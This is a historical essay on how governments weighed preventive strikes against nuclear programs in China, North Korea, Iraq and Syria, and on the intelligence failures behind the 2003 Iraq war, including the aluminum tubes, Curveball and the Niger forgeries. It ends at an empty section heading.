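Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, was the first civilian official to work out in detail what a Chinese bomb would change and what an attack would achieve. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the foreseeable future. Because American forces could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States, he thought China's leaders would be very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon first unless the mainland was under attack. He expected the bomb to bring China prestige and political influence, which the United States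 could counter by reassuring its allies.

In his second study, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Johnson (1964) examined whether an attack would be worthwhile. He estimated that even a successful one would put the plants out of operation for only four or five years. China could then rebuild, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. Lasting damage would require destroying research laboratories and probably killing scientists, and a laboratory can look like any other building in a photograph.

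Johnson also doubted that the Americans had found all the targets. They believed there was a reactor at Baotou and an "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou. If bombers destroyed both and China tested a bomb anyway, the United States would have suffered the political damage of an attack and gained very little. The intelligence was worse than he knew, because Baotou had no plutonium reactor and Lanzhou was already making bomb material. He thought a team of a hundred Nationalist saboteurs might overpower the guards at one site and damage it before being killed. If they had gone to Baotou, the Lanzhou plant would have kept enriching uranium.

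Political objections were also a major reason for holding back. China might retaliate against Taiwan, and it might use the raid in propaganda as evidence that the United States wanted to keep non-white countries militarily inferior permanently. The United States had also been telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would not matter much, and bombing China to prevent one would have contradicted that message.

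Yet Johnson also saw disadvantages in waiting. Once China had a stock of bombs, an attacker would have to destroy airfields and missile sites as well as factories, and other governments would increasingly regard China as a legitimate nuclear power. He conceded that an early attack would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb. This was a real benefit, since India went on to test a nuclear device in 1974.

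Under the decision rule set out earlier, Johnson judged that a Chinese bomb would do little harm, that an attack was unlikely to have lasting success, and that attacking would have serious drawbacks. Officials disagreed mostly about the harm. Robert Komer, a White House aide, noticed that if Johnson was right about Chinese caution, there was less reason to attack at all. Bundy thought a later summary of Johnson's argument "defused the issue too much". In October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths. George Rathjens of the arms control agency, who criticised Johnson's study that December, argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. Better photographs could not have settled these disagreements, because none of them were about what the photographs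 showed.

On 15 September 1964 Bundy met the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA. They decided to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and to consider attacking the nuclear sites only if fighting with China broke out for some other reason. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union once more about joint action. President Lyndon Johnson approved these decisions the same day. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that his government took it for granted that China would have a bomb.

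The president held back partly because he was running for re-election as the candidate of peace and wanted to keep the growing conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. Weak intelligence made an attack less promising but probably did not decide the matter. Nobody in Washington doubted that China was building a bomb. When the October test showed that the program was further along than analysts had thought, Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack, and the Americans turned him down. A committee the president appointed to study the spread of nuclear weapons also considered attacking China's plants but did not recommend it. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb, and an attack to stop it would have been dangerous and might not have worked.

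China announced on the day of its test that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Mao had spoken casually about surviving a nuclear war, but he did not use the bomb to launch attacks on his neighbours. Burr and Richelson conclude that the State Department and CIA analysts who expected caution were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy.

### Moscow asks the same question in 1969

Five years later, in March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops began fighting on their border. China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked a State Department specialist over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Americans gave him no encouragement, and in September a senior official said publicly that Washington would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. The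 Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport a few days later, and border talks followed. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant to attack or only to frighten China into negotiating. Moscow probably knew more about the Chinese program than Kennedy had, since Soviet engineers had helped plan parts of it. But an attack now risked a long war with a very large country that might still have a few bombs to retaliate with.

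### North Korea, 1994

The Korean crisis began with a measurement. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams, far too little for a bomb.

The inspectors wiped surfaces in the plutonium laboratory at Yongbyon and analysed the dust. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Separating plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the amount in a sample shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel.

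These results proved that the declaration was false, but they did not show whether North Korea had made grams or kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste, and in March 1993 North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

American intelligence had reason to suspect that North Korea had kilograms of plutonium. The Yongbyon reactor had shut down for more than two months in 1989, long enough for North Korea to replace much or all of its fuel. If North Korea had done so, the old fuel could have yielded enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In late 1993, a National Intelligence Estimate gave a better than even chance that North Korea already had one or two bombs. That estimate relied on an assumption about what had happened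 during the shutdown, because no one had seen the plutonium or a weapon.

Inspectors could have tested the assumption by measuring the fuel still in the reactor. Each rod's radioactivity depends on how long it has been in the reactor and where it sat. If the fuel was the original load from 1986, North Korea could not have taken much plutonium from it, but if it was loaded in 1989, an earlier batch was missing. The inspectors asked to set aside about 300 of the roughly 8,000 rods and record their positions. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor without letting them do so, and mixed up the rods. By early June the IAEA reported that it could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history this way.

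Unloading the fuel rods also created a second, more obvious danger. The rods now lay in a cooling pond at Yongbyon and held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. If North Korea expelled the inspectors and separated the plutonium, the United States might never find it.

Secretary of Defense William Perry had the military prepare a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plants with precision weapons. He and Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary, wrote in 2002 that they had been highly confident the strike would work without spreading radioactivity. But a strike would not have destroyed any plutonium that North Korea had already hidden, and it might have started a war. Seoul, the South Korean capital, is about 30 miles from the border and within range of North Korean artillery. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* (1997), commanders told Clinton in May to expect 52,000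 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war, along with a great many civilian casualties. The American commander in Korea, General Gary Luck, thought a full war might kill a million people.

Perry kept the plan ready but did not recommend it. The administration chose to seek United Nations sanctions and send more troops to South Korea, though this was risky too, because North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June Clinton and his advisers were discussing the reinforcements at the White House when former president Jimmy Carter, who was visiting Pyongyang as a private citizen, telephoned to report that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, would freeze the program and let the inspectors stay.

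In the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea promised to shut down the Yongbyon reactor, stop building two larger ones and leave the unloaded fuel unprocessed. In return, the United States promised to arrange the supply of two reactors less suited to making bomb material, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running. North Korea did not have to account fully for its old plutonium until much of the construction of the new reactors was complete. The United States had accepted years of uncertainty about whether North Korea already had one or two bombs to stop it from producing many more.

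The harm a war would cause seems to have been the deciding reason not to attack. Unlike the State Department's planners in 1964, Clinton's advisers thought the threat was intolerable, and they were willing to risk a war over sanctions to stop it. They also had good evidence about the fuel that worried them most, since inspectors could see it in the pond. If Carter's visit had failed and North Korea had begun separating plutonium from that fuel, Clinton would have faced a harder choice, and nobody knows what he would have done.

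The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, began separating plutonium from the stored fuel in 2003, and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

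## What evidence led Israel to bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad, and on 6 September 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria was building near the Euphrates. Neither reactor had started up, and neither country had a bomb. American presidents had considered similar strikes on China and North Korea but held back, partly because an attack might have started a large war. Israel took that risk twice, on very different evidence. Foreign engineers worked at the Iraqi reactor every day, and governments argued about what Iraq might do with it, while Syria hid its reactor from everyone but the North Koreans who helped to build it.

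### The reactor outside Baghdad

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, but its leaders were considering nuclear weapons by 1971, according to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Iraq first asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. It was a gas-graphite reactor, the type North Korea later built at Yongbyon. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt Osiris-class reactor, which scientists use to test how materials withstand radiation, and a much smaller reactor. The French named the larger one Osirak, from "Osiris" and "Iraq".

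Several facts suggested that Iraq wanted more than research. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that the French deal was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, whatever its declared purpose. Ford (2005), a US Air Force officer who interviewed Israeli policymakers, adds in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* that Iraq had barely used the research reactor it already had from the Soviet Union. Italy sold Iraq "hot cells", shielded laboratories where technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel. Technicians also use hot cells to prepare radioactive materials for hospitals and industry, so Ford goes too far in thinking that Iraq's could only have been for separating plutonium.

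Iraq could have tried to make a bomb from the reactor's fuel. France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93 percent, which is weapons-grade, and shipped about 12 kilograms in 1980. The IAEA estimates a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms. France had also developed Caramel, a fuel with too little uranium-235 for a bomb, but Iraq rejected it and France kept to the original contract. French officials told Washington about secret precautions, such as irradiating the fuel before delivery to make it dangerous to handle. According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of a study by the National Security Archive in Washington, nobody knows whether the French also told Israel.

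The other route was plutonium. Iraqi technicians could have put ordinary uranium into empty positions in the reactor's core, or packed a "blanket" of it around the core. Neutrons from the fuel would have turned some of this uranium into plutonium, which would then have needed separating in a hot cell. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium because a reactor cooled by ordinary water has few neutrons to spare. Estimates of its output varied widely. Reiter collected most of the figures below, and the CIA's come from *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), its assessment of what a rebuilt reactor could do. Reiter says even the most advanced bomb design needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, so a first bomb would have taken longer than the times shown.

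| Who estimated | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium inside the core | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| CIA, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | 6 months |

Every figure holds only if nobody interfered. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Running the reactor hard enough would also have used about six loads of French fuel instead of the normal three or four, which the CIA thought France was bound to notice. Under the contract, French technicians would stay at the site until 1989 and file daily reports, and IAEA inspectors would visit every two to four weeks. The CIA strongly believed Iraq would find it very hard to build a blanket without the French or the IAEA detecting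 it.

Critics of the inspections, including former IAEA official Roger Richter, had some good points. After Iranian aircraft bombed the site, Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months in late 1980, saying the building was unsafe. Iraq and the inspectors had not yet agreed on cameras, and Iraq could make cameras useless by ordering a blackout during its war with Iran. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed while the inspectors were kept out and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. If Iraq had expelled everyone, it would have lost its fuel supply. The Iraqi physicist Imad Khadduri wrote that this loss alone would have ended any attempt.

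The inspections and France's control of the fuel would therefore probably have stopped Iraq from using Osirak to build a bomb in the 1980s, but they could not stop Iraqi scientists from learning how to run a large reactor. Belfer Center research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, which used Iraqi sources that came to light later, found that Iraq wanted Osirak for this experience and meant to use it if it ever got a better reactor that nobody inspected.

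### Begin's decision

Before bombing Iraq's reactor, Israel spent about six years trying to stop the sale. Its ministers and ambassadors repeatedly raised the reactor with France from April 1975, and also lobbied Italy, West Germany and the United States. In April 1979 explosives damaged the reactor cores in a French warehouse shortly before shipment, and in June 1980 Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq, was murdered in a Paris hotel. Most accounts attribute both to Israel. The sabotage delayed the project, but France repaired the equipment and continued with the contract.

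Prime Minister Menachem Begin raised a possible attack with his cabinet in October 1980. Ford reports that Begin favoured it but wanted more talks with France and the United States, until his ambassador in Washington told him that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. That was far more than the 12 kilograms France had sent, though some of the difference may have been Soviet fuel for the older reactor. Begin called an emergency meeting, and the cabinet approved an attack in principle by ten votes to six.

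Yitzhak Hofi, head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and Yehoshua Saguy, head of military intelligence, both opposed bombing Iraq's reactor. They agreed that Saddam was hostile but thought the danger was still some years off. Doubters in the government and the intelligence services estimated that Iraq could not have enough material for a bomb before 1985. The Iranian air raid had also driven away many of the foreign workers, which slowed the project further. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin opposed an attack too, and several officials feared it would endanger Israel's new peace with Egypt. Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir, Ariel Sharon, and the military chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, supported an attack. Begin was also acting as his own defence minister, so he heard less dissent than he might have.

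Begin's parents had died in the Holocaust, and he saw Saddam as another Hitler. He judged the harm that an Iraqi bomb could do, *h* in the decision rule, to be so great that no argument about when Iraq might get one could change his mind, even when an intelligence chief told him that the probability was low for now.

Begin acted in June 1981 because he believed the reactor would soon be too dangerous to bomb. An Israeli statement reproduced in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history* said that the reactor would be ready at the start of July or September, and Begin argued that bombing it after that would spread fallout over Baghdad. The Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, who inspected the wreck in 1982, disputed the claim about fallout. Amos Yadlin flew one of the attacking aircraft and later headed Israeli military intelligence. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), written for INSS, a research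 institute in Tel Aviv, he says that an early attack on a reactor is feasible but looks illegitimate, and that by the time other countries would accept an attack, the reactor is running and it is too late.

Begin also faced an election on 30 June and was behind in the polls in May. He believed that the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, would never order the strike. Ford concludes that domestic politics was the main reason for the strike. But Begin had won cabinet approval eight months earlier and had planned to attack well before the campaign, so the election is a better explanation for the timing of the strike than for the decision to attack.

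Peres thought Israel should wait. He had run Israel's nuclear dealings with France in the 1950s, and in a secret letter that May he warned Begin that "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst". Begin postponed a raid planned for 10 May, the day François Mitterrand, who was a friend of Peres and opposed the Iraqi contract, won the French presidency. Mitterrand's foreign minister said on 26 May that France would honour the existing agreements, and by then Begin was unwilling to wait and see whether Mitterrand would tighten them. After the raid, France did insist that any rebuilt reactor run on Caramel, but Reiter finds no solid evidence that the bombing caused this change. If Mitterrand would have insisted on Caramel anyway, a few more months of diplomacy could have closed off the fuel route without an attack.

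### The raid and Resolution 487

Eight F-16s, escorted by F-15s, flew low across Jordan and Saudi Arabia and dropped sixteen one-ton bombs in under two minutes. Fourteen landed within thirty feet of the reactor's centre. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician, and all the Israeli pilots returned.

On 19 June the United Nations Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487. It strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and to redress for the damage, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. It imposed no penalty, which suited the United States. Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021) describes how Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". President Ronald Reagan held back some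 F-16s that Israel had ordered, then released them within months. The IAEA suspended technical assistance to Israel, and Begin's party won the election.

The US government should have expected the raid. Its ambassador in Israel, Samuel Lewis, had warned in July 1980 that Begin might bomb the reactor, but what the Carter administration knew did not reach the Reagan administration. When Reagan's officials found this out, they softened their position.

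Soon after the raid, Begin promised that Israel would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. This became the Begin doctrine, which holds that no hostile state that calls for Israel's destruction may acquire a nuclear capability. The doctrine sets no standard of evidence. It requires Israel's leaders to judge that a state is hostile and moving towards the capability, and a future prime minister can apply it to a program years from a bomb.

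### Did the raid delay Iraq?

Israel's defenders point out that Iraq lost its only large reactor, France did not rebuild it, and Saddam had no bomb when American forces fought Iraq in 1991. Ford estimates that the raid gained Israel at least five to ten years. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argued in 2004 that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which caused persistent supply and engineering problems. In 1983 the CIA called the raid a significant setback and judged that Iraq could not make material for a bomb before the 1990s without a lot more foreign help.

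Reiter thinks Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case. Osirak would have made little plutonium, and inspectors would probably have caught Iraq making it. Even with enough material, Iraqi scientists had not worked out how to build the explosive lenses that squeeze a bomb's core, or the device that starts the chain reaction. Tamsett's argument also relies on a figure of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above anyone else's estimate.

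The more serious charge is that the raid made the danger worse. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons program before the raid and started one because of it, though the raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. In September 1981 Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had locked up since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants.

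Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. These often-repeated numbers are uncertain. Reiter's footnote cites Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose former co-author said Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. The staff figures imply a 17-fold increase and the money figures a 25-fold one, while Reiter gives 15-fold in another footnote and Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute gives tenfold. It is also unclear how much of the growth came soon after 1981 rather than years later. Several Iraqi scientists agree that the program became much larger, but the numbers don't support a more precise conclusion.

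Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about Iraq's weapons work before the raid. Reiter accepts that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, though the source for this is again Hamza. Braut-Hegghammer finds no significant weapons program before 1981. If Reiter is right, Iraq might have turned to secret enrichment anyway once inspectors had frustrated its efforts at Osirak, and the raid only sped up that shift. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel bombed a program that might have continued for years without clear direction. On both accounts, Saddam wanted a bomb eventually, as Begin believed, but Osirak would have helped him get one less than Begin thought.

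Outsiders noticed little of Iraq's nuclear work after the raid. Two years later, the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" there and thought Iraq's chances depended critically on a foreign country selling it another reactor. The agency's analysts had made a similar assumption in 1964, when they thought China must be using plutonium. But Iraq was by then pursuing uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and it planned to build a thousand more. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. The 1991 war stopped this work, but nobody in Israel could have counted in 1981 on Saddam bringing on such a war by invading Kuwait.

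### The building at al-Kibar

American agencies had been tracking contacts between Syrian and North Korean nuclear specialists for years before 2007. They had also noticed a large, isolated building at al-Kibar, in a desert valley in Deir ez-Zor province, but could not tell what it was. In March 2007 the Mossad got photographs of the inside. According to David Makovsky's "The Silent Strike" (*The New Yorker*, 2012), its agents broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, and copied about three dozen pictures from his computer. The head of the Mossad took the pictures to Washington in April.

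American officials described the evidence to reporters a year later. The photographs showed a reactor vessel under construction, with tubes in its top for fuel and control rods, arranged much like those at Yongbyon. One picture showed Othman beside a North Korean who managed the plant that made Yongbyon's fuel. Satellite images showed that the building had the same outline as the Yongbyon reactor hall until the Syrians hid its shape behind thin outer walls and a false roof. Underground pipes ran to the Euphrates, which could supply cooling water.

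The officials also concluded that Syria had not built the reactor to generate electricity, because no power lines left the building and there was none of the switching equipment that a power station needs. The reactor was also badly suited to research and a long way from any university. Its likely purpose was therefore to produce plutonium, and a country with no power reactors has little use for plutonium except in weapons.

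But analysts had found no plant to make the reactor's fuel, no reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, and no site where anyone was working on weaponization, all of which a weapons program would need. The intelligence agencies therefore had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. One official told the reporters that the agencies did believe the reactor was for weapons, and that their confidence was low because they lacked physical evidence. The agencies had reached this belief by a process of elimination.

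### Why Bush declined and Israel went ahead

In 2007, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush writes in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that he considered an air strike but worried about the reaction to bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. He had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. He told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would say that Syria had a weapons program, which they would not do. He proposed to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it, with force as a last resort. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for an American strike, but he recalls in *In My Time* (2011) that when Bush asked whether anyone agreed with the vice president, none of the other advisers raised a hand.

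Olmert told Bush that he found this plan very disturbing. Exposing the reactor would have given Syria time to move anti-aircraft missiles to the site or start it up, and bombing a running reactor beside the Euphrates could have contaminated the river. The Israelis did not think they needed to find a reprocessing plant before attacking. Under the Begin doctrine, it was enough that a hostile neighbour was secretly building a reactor to make plutonium.

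Israel and the United States were looking at the same photographs, so their decisions differed because of what each stood to lose. Suppose both thought it 60 percent likely that the reactor would lead to a dangerous Syrian bomb, that a strike had a 90 percent chance of stopping it, and that a strike would do either country 20 units of harm. If a Syrian bomb would do 100 units of harm to Israel, the decision rule justifies an Israeli strike at any probability above 22 percent. If it would do only 30 units of harm to the United States, the American threshold is 74 percent. The same 60 percent estimate therefore justifies an Israeli strike but not an American one. Because the American threshold was higher than the estimate, a firmer judgment from his intelligence agencies could have changed Bush's mind.

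These numbers make the Israeli case look better than it was in one respect, because attacking was probably more dangerous for Israel than for the United States. In 1981 Iraq was at war with Iran, did not border Israel, and had no missiles that could reach it. Syria had an army on Israel's border, missiles and chemical weapons. Yadlin, who was head of military intelligence by then, writes that the main problem in 2007 was how to avoid a war afterwards. Israel therefore said nothing about the raid, because its leaders reasoned that if nobody humiliated President Bashar al-Assad in public, he could pretend that little had happened and would not have to retaliate. Assad did not respond, and Israel did not officially admit the attack until March 2018.

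The international response was also much milder than in 1981. Iraq had declared its reactor and accepted inspectors, and the Security Council supported it. Syria had hidden its reactor from the IAEA, and Assad could hardly complain about losing what he said was an ordinary military site. Begin thought the inspectors at Osirak would do little to stop Saddam, while Olmert had no inspectors at al-Kibar to consider.

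### What the inspectors found

Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building in their place before it let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, and Syria then refused further access for years. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (FBC News, *IAEA finds uranium traces in Syria*, 2025). The next month its governing board found Syria in breach of its obligations (Arms Control Association, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*) and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action.

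The rest of the evidence emerged after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site, and inspectors went there in August. They found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 of them made into fuel rods, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. A Yongbyon-type reactor holds about 50 tons. The IAEA now says without qualification that Syria was building a reactor. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

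The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the inspectors also identified the plant that had made the fuel, and a separate location connected with what the IAEA called "planned reprocessing activities". So of the things American analysts had failed to find in 2007, the fuel plant existed and reprocessing was at least planned. The agencies had been right to believe that the plutonium was for weapons, and also right to say that they had little evidence for it. No report so far describes a site where Syrians were designing a bomb.

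Syria never rebuilt the reactor. It had depended on North Korea for the design and much of the equipment, which fits Braut-Hegghammer's view that a state with few nuclear facilities of its own may give up after an attack. But the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway. Yadlin points out that the Islamic State, a jihadist group, later captured the area around al-Kibar and might have seized nuclear material there if the reactor had been running. The bombing removed that risk, but it did not destroy the fuel, which stayed in Syria for almost nineteen years before inspectors saw it.

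## What happened when governments acted on wrong evidence?

President Bush was wary of thin evidence about Syria in 2007 because he had already gone to war on evidence that proved false. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told him in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. American and British forces led an invasion in March 2003, but searchers found no weapons stockpiles or nuclear program. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and, by most counts, well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Official investigators in the United States and Britain later read the secret files, so outsiders can study this false positive more closely than any other.

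### The programs that agencies missed

The 2002 overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs grew out of an earlier underestimate. In November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated program. After the war they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected.

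The agencies had underestimated Iraq's biological weapons even more. Before the war, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected, Iraq admitted to making 30,165 litres and loading some of it into bombs and missile warheads. These figures come from the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator.

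For some years analysts grew more suspicious but did not claim to know more. In 1997, six years after the Gulf War, they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb once it restarted work, but said they could not tell whether it had. UN inspectors left in 1998, after Saddam stopped them from working. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps towards a bomb.

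### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were casings for a small artillery rocket.

The rocket explanation was easy to check. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used this alloy in its 81-millimetre rockets, and the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those rockets' tubes. Yet the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, called rockets a "highly unlikely" use. Its two rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. The CIA became more confident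 because the Army's experts agreed with it. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of them to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run so many.

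The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than the best design. This was reasonable, since American analysts had misjudged China in 1964 by assuming it would take the usual route to a bomb. Investigators after the war also found that Iraq had been accepting lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy tubes abroad to much stricter specifications, which fitted the rocket explanation badly. They attributed this to bureaucratic muddle and engineers' fear of their superiors.

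The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate called Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear program. They were not compelling evidence, because Iraq needed tubes like these for rockets whether or not it wanted centrifuges. An observation should change a judgment only if it is more likely under one explanation than another.

The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program. The Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its program, citing attempts to buy magnets and other equipment and a report about uranium from Africa. Its representative later admitted that the department had not wanted to say otherwise just before a war. So the Estimate recorded only one dissent from its main nuclear judgment, although two agencies had rejected the main evidence for it.

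### Curveball

The agencies had moderate confidence in their nuclear judgment but high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that Iraq could have them. They changed their judgment largely because of Curveball, their code name for an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports from him about mobile factories that made biological agents.

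German intelligence questioned Curveball and would not let the Americans do so. The DIA's spy service did not try to check who he was or how he knew what he claimed, because it thought judging him was a job for analysts. Analysts could tell only whether his story was technically plausible, and an engineer could make a false story plausible.

American intelligence had warnings that Curveball, the Iraqi defector who described mobile biological weapons laboratories, might be unreliable. The one American who met him, in May 2000, noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he did not speak it. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path the trucks he described were supposed to use, and analysts suggested that Iraq had built it to deceive the satellites. In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to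 believe much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

The October 2002 US National Intelligence Estimate attributed its claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories to "multiple sensitive sources". Three of these sources had supplied one report each. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had introduced one of the three, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had declared him a fabricator in May 2002. The DIA forgot to withdraw his report, so analysts used it again.

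In December 2002 CIA officers who dealt with the Germans argued at headquarters against relying on Curveball. A CIA weapons analyst defended him as reliable, and her view prevailed. Accounts still differ on whether the doubts reached the CIA's leaders. One division chief said he told the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that an officer also described telephoning the director, George Tenet, to warn him. McLaughlin and Tenet said they did not recall any such warning. Secretary of State Colin Powell, who had been trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech, described the mobile factories to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring Saddam down.

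### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to ask about it. Niger's former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract, though in 1999 he had suspected that an Iraqi delegation wanted to discuss uranium. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate mentioned the foreign service's report but left it out of its key judgments.

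Days later an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of the supposed agreement. State Department analysts doubted them within weeks. The CIA's weapons analysts did not get copies for months and kept repeating the claim to officials. Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, attributing it to the British government. When the IAEA received the papers, it saw immediately that they were forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports in April, after the invasion had begun.

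Britain said it had other evidence, and an official British review accepted this. But the CIA decided in June 2003 that its own remaining evidence was too thin. The only uranium offer searchers found came from a Ugandan businessman in 2001, and Iraq appears to have turned it down. The Niger report mattered more to the public argument for war than to the Estimate, because only the Department of Energy had given it much weight.

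### What inspectors found before the war

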